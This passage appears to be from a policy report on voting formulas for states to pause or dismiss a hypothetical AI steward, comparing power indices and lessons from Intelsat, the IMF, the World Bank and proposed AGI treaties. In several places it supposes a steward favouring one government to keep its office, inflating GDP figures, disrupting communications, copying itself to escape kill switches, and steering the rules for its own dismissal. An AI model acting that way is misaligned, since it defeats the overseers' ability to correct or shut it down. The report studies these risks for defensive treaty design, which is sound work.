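|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | any four members | 6 |
| Population | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 66.7 | VW, VXYZ | 9 |
| Economy | 15, 25, 5, 40, 15 | 66.7 | VWY, VYZ, WXY, WYZ | 9 |
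| Square root | 6.32, 5.48, 3.87, 3.16, 2.24 | 15.54 (73.7%) | VWX, VWYZ, VXYZ | 6 |
| Double majority | 1 each, and population | 3 members with 65%, or any 4 | VWX, VWY, VWZ, VXY, WXYZ | 10 |

Under the population rule, V and W win together with or without any of the other three members, which makes eight winning coalitions. The ninth is V with X, Y and Z. V is in all nine, W is in eight, and X, Y and Z are in five each, so V has 9 swings, W has 7, and X, Y and Z have 1 each. V's share of the power is 9/19, or 47.4%.

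Under the square-root rule, the square roots of the population shares add up to 21.07, and the square root of the total population, 100, is 10, so the pass mark is ½ × (1 + 10/21.07), or 73.7%. A dismissal passes if its opponents have no more than about 5.5 votes in total. The six cases in which it passes are when nobody objects, when W, X, Y or Z objects alone, and when Y and Z object together.

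The same counting gives the normalised Banzhaf shares for every formula.

| Formula | V | W | X | Y | Z | Can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | nobody |
| Population | 47.4% | 36.8% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | V |
| Economy | 14.3% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 42.9% | 14.3% | Y |
| Square root | 33.3% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 11.1% | V |
| Double majority | 33.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | nobody |
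| Double majority without the clause | 42.9% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% | V |

### Where power departs from population

X has three times as many people as Z but no more power under the population rule. Either one's vote is decisive only when V, X, Y and Z vote for dismissal and W votes against. If the pass mark were 65% instead of two-thirds, V, X and Y could pass a dismissal without Z. Z's vote would then never change a result, as Luxembourg's never did in 1958.

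V can block alone under the population rule because the others have only 60% of the votes. The square-root rule cuts V's share from 40% to 30%, but V can still block alone because the pass mark is higher. Under the economic rule, V loses its veto and Y, which has a tenth of the people, gains one.

These vetoes score higher on the Shapley-Shubik index, which gives V 55% under the population rule and 43% under the square-root rule, and gives Y 53% under the economic rule. The index gives extra weight to unanimous coalitions, which only a member with a veto can defeat by leaving. The two indices agree exactly for the double majority with its clause.

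The clause adds just one winning coalition, that of W, X, Y and Z, which has 60% of the people. This removes V's veto and reduces its share of power from 42.9% to 33.3%. The EU's four-state condition works the same way but hardly affects its members' power, because so few coalitions depend on it.

Square-root weights should give each state power in proportion to its votes, but here they do so only roughly. W has twice X's population and Y has twice Z's, but the two members of each pair have equal power. The gaps between the five members' shares of votes and of power add up to 15 percentage points. For the square-root rule, *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem* (Kurz and Napel, 2012) reports a total gap of 9 points among the EU's six founders and less than a tenth of a point with 27 members. A small body has few possible rules to choose from. Ignoring which member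 is which, there are only 117 weighted rules for five members, but nearly a billion for nine.

The double majority with its clause comes closer to the square-root ideal than the square-root rule does, with a total gap of 10 points. It has the same winning coalitions as a single vote in which the members have 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes and need 8 of the 12, and each member's share of the power equals its share of those votes. This is partly luck, but it shows why a drafter with few members should list the possible rules instead of relying on a formula designed for many.

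### A steward that harms X and Z

Suppose the steward harms only X and Z, which together have 20% of the people and 20% of the economy. Under every formula, they need votes from two of the three unharmed members to dismiss it, but which two are enough depends on the formula.

| Formula | Support X and Z need | If the steward favours Y, can the other four dismiss it? | Members that could save it by joining Y |
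|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | any two of V, W and Y | yes | any one |
| Population | V, and either W or Y | yes | V or W |
| Economy | Y, and either V or W | no | none needed |
| Square root | V, and either W or Y | yes | V, W or X |
| Double majority | any two of V, W and Y | yes | V or W |

Equal votes and the double majority serve the injured members best because no single government can block the correction. Under the other three formulas, the injured members must persuade one particular government, and the steward could try to keep its position by pleasing that government.

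Even with a lower pass mark, X and Z could not start a pause alone under most of the formulas. If a third of the votes could start a short pause, they could do so under equal votes, where they have 40%, but not under the square-root rule, where they have 29%, or under the population and economic rules, where they have 20%. Under a double majority that let either test start a pause, they would need one more member, which could be any of the other three.

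### A steward that favours Y

Now suppose the steward enriches Y at the expense of everyone else, and Y votes to keep it. The other four have 90% of the population, and four of the five formulas let them dismiss the steward. The economic rule does not, because it gives them only 60% of the votes.

The steward's favouritism may have created Y's veto. If the steward had doubled Y's economy while the others did not grow, Y's earlier share would have been 25%, and the other four could have dismissed the steward with 75% of the votes.

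The last column of the table shows how well each formula holds up if the steward wins over a second government. Equal votes do worst among the four formulas that pass the first test, because Y and Z could keep the steward in office with 15% of the people. Under the square-root rule, Y would need the support of X or a larger member, and Y and X together have 25% of the people. Under the population rule and the double majority, Y would need V or W, so the members keeping the steward in office would have at least 40% of the people.

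Both crises assume that each government votes as nearly all its people wish. If opinion within countries is divided, W, Y and Z could dismiss the steward under the economic rule with the support of thin majorities of their people, who together make up less than a quarter of humanity. Dismissal could pass with the support of as little as about 30% of humanity under equal votes and the double majority, and about 35% under the population and square-root rules. Życzkowski and Słomczyński give a similar example with seven states, in which a double majority requiring half of the states, and states that contain half of the people, passes a measure that 61% of the people oppose. Square-root votes, also with a pass mark of half, reject it.

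### If the mandate lapses by default

Under the population rule, nine of the 32 possible coalitions can dismiss the steward, which otherwise stays in office. If the mandate instead lapses unless two-thirds of the votes renew it, the same nine coalitions can renew it, and it lapses in the other 23 cases. If each member voted by coin toss, the steward's chance of losing office would rise from 28% to 72%.

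V could end the mandate alone, and W could end it with any other member. X, Y and Z could not end it even together, because V and W can renew it with 70% of the votes. The change of default therefore does not help X and Z in the first crisis if votes follow population. It does not help them under the economic rule or the double majority either, because V, W and Y would renew the mandate. It does help them under equal votes, where V, W and Y are one vote short of renewing it, and under the square-root rule, where V, W and Y have 71.0% of the votes and need 73.7%.

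In the second crisis, the lapse rule removes Y's protection. Y wants the steward to stay and has 40% of the economic votes, which is far too few to renew the steward's mandate. But Y could end the mandate by itself at any renewal.

### What five members cannot show

The five-member world exaggerates the effect of small changes. V, X and Y have exactly 65% of the people, so if one person moved from X to Z, they would no longer win under the double majority. The power shares would become 30.4% each for V and W and 13.0% each for X, Y and Z, which would raise Z's share by more than half. The square-root rule is nearly as sensitive to its pass mark. Życzkowski and Słomczyński offer a simpler pass mark, ½ + 1/√(πn), which depends only on the number of members, so governments need not change it each year. For five members it gives 75.2% instead of 73.7%, enough to give W a veto. *Square root voting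 in the Council of the European Union* (2007) found that even rounding the weights can bring power closer to the ideal or move it further away. With nearly 200 states, a single coalition would hardly matter, and the two pass marks would be almost the same.

No real state has 40% of the world's people, so none could block a dismissal alone under a two-thirds population rule. The vetoes in the example therefore illustrate the risk from blocs of states, or from economic shares that a steward has inflated.

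The example also makes dismissal look too easy, since between 19% and 31% of its coalitions can dismiss the steward. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, found that only about one in 87,000 coalitions among the IMF's 188 members could win a decision that needs 85% of the votes. He used the votes members held in February 2016, when many had not yet received their larger quotas.

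In a large body with a high pass mark, the normalised Banzhaf index can hide a veto. On the 2015 votes, Kurz found that the United States and Japan each had 2.851% of the power over 85% decisions, although only the United States could block one alone. The Shapley-Shubik index gave the United States 18.9% and Japan 6.5%. Other indices can give small members no power at all. The Felsenthal index counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, and under the five-member population rule the only such coalition is V and W. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) applied the index to the IMF, and only 77 of 188 countries scored above zero. Next to any table of power shares, a drafter should therefore list the members that can block a decision alone.

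In the five-member world, a single list of votes can replace the double majority. Kurz and Napel (2015) proved in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* that even six lists, with a pass mark to meet on each, could not reproduce the EU's double majority when the union had 28 members. A government under such a rule therefore cannot sum up its position in one number of votes, which may make the rule harder to defend at home.

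The example can also represent five blocs of states that always vote together. The results then depend on which states belong to which bloc, and the indices may differ on whether forming a bloc increases its members' combined power. Kovács and colleagues calculated that if France and Germany always voted alike in the EU Council, their combined Banzhaf share would fall from 22.3% to 18.4%, while their combined Shapley-Shubik share would rise from 31.7% to 41.1%.

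The crisis tests carry over to a large body better than the power shares do, because they need no assumption about how often each coalition forms. A drafter can name the states that a particular failure would harm, add up their votes under each formula and see which other states' support they would still need. With nearly 200 states, it is hard to choose which failures to test, because a steward could harm many different groups of states and nobody can list them all beforehand.

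## Reaching agreement on a formula: Intelsat and the proposals for AI bodies

Unlike the five states in the last example, real governments would have to agree on a formula, and the strongest of them could refuse any they disliked.

### What sets each state's share

In practice, a state's votes depend on how well it could do without an agreement, what it would contribute, and whether the body could work without it. The mathematician John Nash published a simple model of such bargaining in 1950. Suppose states A and B could together build a system worth 100. Alone, A could build one worth 60 and B one worth 10. Cooperating adds 30, and if they split that gain equally, A gets 75 and B gets 25.

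B can get more without contributing more. If A needs a part that only B makes, and B can credibly refuse to sell it, A's own system might be worth only 40. Cooperating then adds 50, so A gets 65 and B gets 35. The Netherlands is in B's position. It has about 0.2% of the world's people, so a population formula would give it almost no votes. But it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so any group of states that wanted to build AGI would need Dutch cooperation.

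Most countries that would live under a steward have nothing to withhold, so they have little to bargain with. Their votes would therefore depend on how much the powerful states valued their consent.

Large states can also bargain by leaving. GATT, the trade agreement that came before the World Trade Organization, gave each member one vote. When some members resisted new commitments, the major trading powers agreed to withdraw and sign a new treaty creating the WTO. Members that wanted to keep trading with them on favourable terms had to join too. Some complained of coercion, but according to Forethought they had little choice. The Western powers had accepted equal votes in GATT because it was mostly a negotiating forum and withdrawal was easy. A steward would do more than host negotiations and would be harder to leave, so states would probably fight harder over the votes before signing.

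### Intelsat's interim terms

The United States could have built a global satellite system by itself in the early 1960s. It wanted the good publicity of an international organisation and gave up some control to get it. It also needed partners, because someone at the other end had to connect each transatlantic call, and governments ran most of Europe's telephone networks. The Europeans had no communications satellites, so without a deal they would have had to buy the service from the Americans.

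The founders of Intelsat based its votes on telephone traffic, counting international calls and domestic calls over more than 2,000 km. Including the domestic calls favoured the United States, since few other founders were large enough to have many calls over that distance. In 1964 the United States got 61% of the votes, Western Europe 30.5%, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Later members could take up to 17% between them, and every existing share would shrink in proportion, which would still leave the United States with just over half.

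With a simple majority, the United States could therefore have decided everything. The interim terms instead listed 14 key decisions, including the budget, the type of satellite and the charges for using the system, on which the governing committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a decision needed the support of the United States and other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. After 60 days, the share needed from other members fell to 8.5% for decisions on the satellites, budget, contracts and launches.

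| Members voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at first (12.5%) | Enough after 60 days (8.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4% | no | no |
| Canada, Australia, Japan | 8.5% | no | yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan, France | 14.6% | yes | yes |
| Britain, France | 14.5% | yes | yes |

The lower threshold equaled the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, so after 60 days the United States could go ahead without European support. The higher threshold required at least 4 points from Europe, which Britain, France or West Germany could supply alone. The Europeans could therefore block a decision only if they stayed almost completely united, and Britain had insisted that they be free to vote separately. If new members had taken their full 17% and the thresholds had stayed the same, the United States could have found the extra 12.5% it needed without Europe.

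The Europeans still had good reasons to sign. They got a share in a system they could not yet build themselves, and two months to bargain over decisions they disliked. The terms were also temporary, so a weak position in 1964 would not bind them permanently.

### How the American share came down

Governments began negotiating permanent terms in 1969, and the terms took effect in 1973. Each member's votes now depended on how much it used Intelsat's own system, but the United States could hold no more than 40%. On the board of governors, a substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight.

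The second route removed the American veto. With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop its opponents from reaching two-thirds, but it needed the support of three other governors to stop them from using the second route. The EU similarly requires at least four states to block a decision on population grounds.

A separate assembly of governments, where each state had one vote, could amend the agreement if two-thirds of the states approved and together held two-thirds of the investment, or if 85% of the states approved, whatever they had invested. A steward's treaty could use a similar override to keep a few heavily weighted states from protecting the steward against nearly everyone else.

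The United States probably gave way because its bargaining position had weakened. Many more countries were using the system, and European governments were developing satellites and rockets. The United States also still had by far the largest vote. Countries outside the bargain had less influence on it. The Soviet Union, which was not a founding member, set up its own satellite organisation in 1971.

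If votes over an AI steward were allocated by use, the states that depended on it most would have the most say. They would be the first to suffer from its mistakes, but also the most reluctant to switch it off.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The published proposals for AI bodies cover building advanced AI or halting it, not correcting a steward. Their voting rules are still useful to a drafter because they reflect judgments about what the leading states would accept.

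Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as an alternative to more familiar models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, on the grounds that AGI would have mainly commercial uses. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill develops this idea into a specific plan with a draft treaty. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and their votes would be based on their equity.

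| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% together |
| Countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that do not train frontier models without permission | 10% together |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% together |

Countries would split half of the 10% equally and the other half by population. India, with more than a sixth of humanity, would get about 1%. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so most of the world would have equity but no seat. The plan describes its choice of founders as unjust to most of the world's population, but possibly the only feasible way to get any real international control.

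Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and the other 48% of the equity would carry no power over them. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

| Voting yes | Share of votes | Two-thirds of votes? | Six founders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | no | no |
| United States and all later buyers | 75% | yes | no |
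| All nine founders | 67% | yes | yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | no | yes |

The United States can block any major decision. The nine founders together have just enough votes to pass one without outside help. The eight smaller founders would hold an average of 1.9% each, so if one with an average share voted no, the other founders would need outside support. The strongest check on the United States in the plan is that any four founders can block a decision by withholding their agreement, even though four of the smaller ones would have only about 7.5% of the votes.

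The draft treaty omits this check. It requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, which the United States could reach with the later buyers alone. The omission may be an oversight, but it would transfer most of the smaller founders' power to whoever bought the remaining shares.

The treaty also needs to specify what the two-thirds is a share of. Companies may buy equity but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and a major decision needed two-thirds of the voting equity, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could pass the decision alone. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. If countries in good standing had no votes either, as the draft's list of their benefits suggests, the American share would be 52 out of 67, or 78%.

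Counting all equity has the opposite effect, because shares held by companies then in effect become permanent votes against. If companies held 23%, the eight smaller founders could block a major decision with their 15%, since everyone else would have only 62%. A single phrase in the treaty would decide whether the United States could act alone or needed nearly everyone's support. The founders' condition would prevent it from acting alone under either reading.

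The draft's list of major decisions covers constraints on the AI's constitution, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and amendments to the treaty, but it does not mention shutting a model down. A lawyer could argue that the decision to deploy includes the decision to withdraw, but on a plain reading a shutdown is an ordinary decision. The United States could then order or refuse a shutdown against the wishes of every other member. A treaty that used these rules for a steward would have to list pausing and dismissing the steward as major decisions, and it should not let one state decide either alone.

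### Who has leverage over an AI project

The plan offers the United States several reasons to share control. Partners would pay some of the cost and supply talented researchers. They could also give the project priority for scarce chips and deny chips to its rivals.

Partners could also threaten the United States. Countries in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell it equipment, or sell to China instead. Others could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start a rival project of their own. At the extreme, they could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Forethought admits many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country's AGI could leave them powerless. It also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under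 the plan.

That argument also shows that a better bargain would be hard to get. If smaller states wanted real power to correct a steward, including the power to overrule the United States, they would be asking for much more and would need stronger threats. Under the plan, they would form a coalition before approaching Washington. Intelsat's history supports forming the coalition first, since Europe's veto depended on unity that Britain was unwilling to promise.

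Agreement also depends on how powerful American leaders expect AI to become. If they expect it to be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost is a good reason to join. If they expect it to improve itself explosively, they will pay far more for control, but other countries will also take greater risks to avoid being left out. Forethought thinks the first case is more probable, but that an international project is more likely in the second.

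Like Intelsat, the plan begins with temporary terms. Permanent ones would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Waiting helped Intelsat's smaller members, who gained technical strength in the meantime, but it might weaken smaller states under this plan. Once the project had AGI, it might learn to design and make its own chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands would have nothing to withhold. Smaller states should therefore settle the rules for correction before AGI arrives, while the project still needs what they supply.

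China would not be a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse. The plan also leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance as a chipmaker, to make China more likely to join later. Evidently, even a state that is needed can be left out if including it would keep out a more powerful one.

### Two powers and a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The two countries would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would act unanimously. Other countries could join the treaty without joining the Council.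 The Council might later admit states with great power or particular leverage over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that its members can change the agreement quickly.

For two equal members, unanimity and simple majority are the same rule, because one vote out of two is not a majority. The choice starts to matter when a third member joins. Under unanimity, one of the four possible coalitions can act in a council of two, compared with one of 32 in a council of five. Scher and colleagues are right that a small council is more flexible, but this two-member council would represent only about a fifth of humanity.

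Unanimity suits a halt on AI training better than it would suit a steward. If the United States and China cannot agree to loosen the limits on training, the limits stay in place and nobody builds a dangerous superintelligence. If they could not agree to correct a superintelligent steward, it would keep operating uncorrected. A drafter who borrowed the rule would therefore also need to reverse the default, for example by requiring both powers to agree before the steward's mandate could continue.

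The treaty's technical body could act faster than the Council. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the body's Director-General could make emergency changes to key limits for up to 30 days, after which they would need the Council's approval. Technical staff could also pause a training run that alarmed them. Both powers would work well for a steward, since an inspector could pause it before the states voted.

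Under the 30-day rule, however, either the United States or China could end an emergency change by withholding approval. A paused steward would therefore be running again within a month if one Council member supported it. It would be safer for a pause to continue until a majority voted to end it. The treaty should also specify whether a single Council member could cancel an emergency measure early, since MIRI's agreement gives Council members a general power to veto the technical body's decisions.

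The Council would have to agree unanimously on the Director-General, so each power could block anyone it thought too quick to act. A state could also leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, during which the other members could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. An arrangement like this would not work for a state leaving a steward that still governed the rest of the world.

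### Votes that investors can buy

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Different classes of share could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Everyone might be able to buy the one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy the others, and the founders and other key parties might receive the most powerful class. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how far votes can depart from money invested.

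| Class | Votes per share | Number of shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 989,000 | 98.9% | 47.3% |
| B | 10 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 47.9% |

The owners of 0.1% of the shares would have nearly half the votes. If each class voted as a bloc, any two classes could form a majority, so class B would have as much power as either of the others.

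Bostrom also suggests limiting purchases from any one foreign country to perhaps 20% of the shares. In this example the limit would do little, because a country could hold nearly half the votes with 0.1% of the shares. A limit on votes would work better. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority, a country with 20% of the votes could not block one alone, although two such countries together could. If votes were based on GDP at market prices, a 20% cap on every country's votes would currently affect only the United States, which has about 26% of the world economy.

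Poor people would have little say in such a company. Bostrom accepts this but compares it with the likely alternatives, such as an American government project that gave the other 96% of humanity no ownership. Bostrom roughly estimates that shareholding around the world, though very unequal, is somewhat less unequal than that. This is a fair defence of the model for its purpose, which is building AGI, but a weaker defence of shareholder votes over a steward, because the people most in need of a correction might own no shares and the shareholders might be profiting from the fault.

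The country where the company was based could overrule the shareholders by law, banning a product or stopping the development of more advanced models. In Bostrom's main example that country is the United States, so one state would again hold the strongest power of correction, however the shares were divided. Other governments could regulate the company's products within their borders and, as a last resort, seize any data centres there.

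### China's organisation and the UN's bodies

The most recent AI body with an explicit voting rule is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, a council of all members decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend.

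With 29 members, 20 must attend, and 14 votes are enough if everyone present votes. (Magliveras says 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13.) So just under half of the members could make a decision, and fewer could if some abstained. The agreement takes effect after only three states have ratified it. Two members would then be a quorum, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstained. A rule based on attendance would be risky for a vote to dismiss a steward, since a government might stay away out of fear or because the steward had disrupted its communications.

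SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members and notes that most have limited technology of their own. The list does not include the United States, India or any EU country. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

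China could have asked for extra votes in WAICO, as the United States did in Intelsat in 1964, but it probably gave up little by accepting equal ones. WAICO will share technology, train people and coordinate standards for civilian AI, and it has no authority over any country's AI systems. China will also have influence as the host and most advanced member. WAICO is therefore further evidence that a great power will accept one vote per state when the votes cannot hurt it, but we can infer little from it about what voting rules China would accept for a steward.

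The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras sees no prospect that either will lead to binding rules, so neither is a model for a vote that a steward would have to obey.

### Switches and divided keys

Forethought and Bostrom both suggest technical safeguards that amount to voting rules. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. Bostrom mentions a scheme in which an agreed number of key holders, acting together, could remotely disable critical AI hardware. In all three schemes, each state has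 one vote and the number of votes needed is built into the equipment.

The pass mark strongly affects how easily the founders can switch the AI off. If any one of nine founders can do it, 511 of the 512 possible coalitions have that power. If it took six founders, as decrypting the weights does, only 130 would. But when one founder is enough, that founder could also stop the AI by mistake or use the switch as a threat. If each had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is about 17%. If it took two founders, the chance that at least two would do so in the same year falls to about 1%, and a steward trying to stay on would still have to win over eight of the nine.

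Such devices could give smaller states more power than any vote share they could realistically negotiate. They could also enforce a correction without the steward's cooperation, which an ordinary vote cannot do. But half of the project's computing would be in the United States, where the government could seize the data centres and perhaps disconnect the switches. A steward that could copy itself elsewhere could escape the switches. A switch can also only stop the steward, so states that wanted to change its instructions would still need a vote and a steward that accepted the result.

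## How a formula fails after it is adopted

A formula for correcting the steward may be sensible when states adopt it, but twenty years later the votes may no longer match their populations and economies. Updating the votes usually requires the consent of some members who would lose by the change. This consent has been hard to get at the World Bank and the IMF.

### The World Bank's review

Since 2010 the World Bank's members have checked their shareholdings against the Bank's formula every five years, but they don't have to act on the result. The latest review ended in April 2026 without changing anyone's votes. The 45 members with too few shares together held 47.5% of the total, and the 144 with too many held 52.5%, according to the Development Committee, a group of ministers that advises the Bank and the IMF.

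Bank staff presented 17 simulations of possible changes. Some spread 200,000 or more new shares across all members by formula, some gave 30,000 only to under-represented members, and others protected developing countries from losing share. One raised the basic votes that every member gets equally. Issuing new shares requires 75% of the votes and raising basic votes requires 85%, and neither had enough support.

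If votes matched shares exactly, the 45 under-represented members would be 27.5 points short of the 75% needed for a change, even if they all voted together. Members holding more than half of the remaining votes would also have to agree to shrink their own share. The report does not name the governments that objected, so it is unclear whether the members who would have lost share blocked the change. Some under-represented members may have objected too, since new shares cost money and several countries were already struggling to pay for shares from an earlier increase.

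The 2020 review ended the same way, and the next is due in 2030. Members agreed to set up a working group on low-income countries and to pay for more research analysts in the largest constituencies, but neither measure changes how votes are allocated. In its closing statement, the Development Committee (2026) only acknowledged the report.

### The IMF's missing formula

When the IMF's governors approved the 50% quota increase in December 2023, they gave the executive board until June 2025 to develop ways of realigning members' shares, including a new formula, as Context.ph reported. In April 2025, the Diriyah Declaration called for a smaller first step, in which the board would write general principles to guide later talks. June passed without a formula, and in October the IMF's ministerial committee was still waiting for the principles, which were now due by spring 2026 (IMF (2025)).

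The board finished the principles in April 2026, and the ministers endorsed them as a significant collective achievement (IMF (2026)). The principles contain no formula and no date for one. According to them, members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own four tests. Changes should reduce gaps in representation and protect the poorest members, while "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The IMF does not give a number for "excessive". China's share is about 8 percentage points below what the 2008 formula would give it, so if the limit were one point per review, closing the gap would take about eight reviews, or 40 years.

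The quota increase was still waiting for American consent in October 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 14 October that the United States was working to secure congressional approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The first of several deadlines had been mid-November 2024 (Bretton Woods Project, 2024). A wish to protect American voting power cannot explain the delay, because the increase leaves every member's share and the American veto unchanged, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out. Congress took five years to approve the previous increase, agreed in 2010, and two members had still not consented to theirs in late 2025.

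At the October 2026 meetings in Bangkok, ministers again urged members to finish their approvals. TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议* reports that Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, asked for early agreement on a new formula, with a timetable and a roadmap. Bessent also spoke of a new formula, but said that the IMF has enough money and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. The IMF cannot change a member's quota without the member's consent, so it corrects shares by distributing new quotas unequally, which it cannot do if it needs no new money.

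One warning sign of outdated weights is that members begin to act outside the weighted system. While quotas have stalled, the IMF has kept up its lending capacity partly with credit lines from individual members. Japan, with 6.5% of quotas, provides over 18% of the IMF's main set of standing credit lines. China, with 6.4% of quotas, provides nearly 11% of a second set, which consists of bilateral loans. Similarly, large states might make private agreements with a steward because their votes gave them too little say. The body that votes on corrections would then oversee less and less of what the steward did.

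### Updating without a vote

The United States had the same problem with the House of Representatives. The 1920 census showed that people had moved to the cities, so a new division of seats would have taken some from rural states, and Congress did not pass one for the whole decade. A 1929 law solved the problem by making the division follow from each census unless Congress chose otherwise.

The EU's yearly population update works the same way. The Council's rules require it to adopt the new figures and specify where they come from. Germany's 2022 census found about 1.4 million fewer people than officials had estimated, and a later update lowered Germany's share of the population test. No government had to persuade Germany to accept the lower share, whereas a change of similar size at the IMF could take years of negotiation.

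With automatic updating, states must agree at the start on the formula and a trusted source of data, before anyone knows who will gain. Only the data is updated. The EU's 55% and 65% thresholds, for example, still cannot change unless every member agrees, so a flaw in the formula's design remains until they all agree to fix it. Errors in the data also carry over automatically into the voting weights.

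### Population and GDP after AGI

Forethought argues that countries in an AGI project should have fixed voting power, because if votes were allocated by population, a country could use advanced AI to multiply its population and take control. The new people could be digital citizens, or children born from artificial wombs and raised by robots.

Under a formula with votes by population and a two-thirds pass mark, a state with 1% of the world's people could block every correction alone once its population had grown about fifty-fold, if other populations stayed the same. If the state doubled its population every year, this would take less than six years. Square-root weights with the Jagiellonian pass mark would raise the required growth to about 2,000-fold, which would take 11 years at the same rate. Digital citizens might double much faster than once a year, since the limit would be computing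 power.

Refusing to count digital citizens would remove the quickest way for a government to manufacture its own electorate. But Forethought also notes that digital minds may have moral status and would go unrepresented. If they are people, the treaty would exclude some of those the steward governs. No voting formula can settle whether that is worse than letting governments manufacture voters, so the treaty's drafters would have to decide.

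GDP can move faster than population even now. Ireland's official GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies had moved assets such as patents there. In 2014 Nigeria updated how it measured its economy, which raised its GDP figure by 89%. Neither country was trying to gain votes, but a government that wanted them could raise its GDP deliberately by offering low taxes to companies that book their profits there.

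A steward would make GDP figures even less meaningful. It could raise a favoured state's GDP by placing production there, and hosting its patents could make a country's economy look far larger than it is. The steward could also make countries better off without raising their GDP. GDP values free public services at what they cost to provide, so if the steward supplied free medical care at almost no cost, a country might receive excellent care and look no richer than before.

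Independent statisticians help, but they work for institutions that need members' support. In 2021 an outside law firm reported that World Bank staff had altered China's data in a ranking of business regulations, under pressure from senior leaders who were seeking support for a capital increase. Those leaders disputed the findings. A sensible warning system would flag sudden jumps in the data, changes of method shortly before an update, and figures that only one agency can check.

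### Frozen weights, caps and expiry dates

Freezing the weights stops manipulation completely, but Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights drift away from fair ones and could eventually become very disproportionate. Ordinary population change is enough to cause this. By UN estimates, Europe's share of the world's population has fallen from about 22% in 1950 to about 9% now, while Africa's has grown from 9% to 19%. A population formula frozen in 1950 would now give Europeans more than four times as many votes per person as Africans.

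A cap limits how quickly a state's weight can change. The most useful cap for a population formula would ignore growth above about 4% a year, since hardly any country grows faster than that without mass immigration. The table applies each method to a state that starts with 1% of the world's people and doubles its population every year.

| How the votes follow population | Time until the state can block a correction alone |
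|---|---|
| Proportional, updated every year | under 6 years |
| Square root, updated every year | 11 years |
| Proportional, counting growth up to 4% a year | about 100 years |
| Frozen | never |

The cap would hardly affect a country growing at 3% a year through births, which would keep gaining votes as it should. It would be unfair to a country that took in millions of refugees in one year, because its votes would take some years to catch up, but that seems acceptable. A cap works less well for GDP, because no rate of growth separates real development from accounting changes. If a drafter has to include an economic term to persuade large economies to join, freezing it and giving it an end date would be safer than updating it.

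Forethought's proposal also starts with temporary terms, as Intelsat did, and their end date limits how outdated frozen weights can become. But an end date works only if the treaty specifies what happens when members fail to agree on new terms. If the old weights continue, the states they favour have no reason to negotiate, and members end up extending another deadline. If the votes revert to one per state, small states can gain by refusing every offer. A better fallback is the original formula with current figures and the growth cap, since no state can be sure years ahead that it will gain from it.

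Forethought expects later negotiators to do better partly because AGI and superintelligence would help them think. That is a reasonable hope for most questions of world government, but an AI advising on the correction formula would have a conflict of interest, because it would be helping to write the rules for its own dismissal. States should therefore settle the formula and its fallback first, and leave other matters for the later talks.

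### Buying votes

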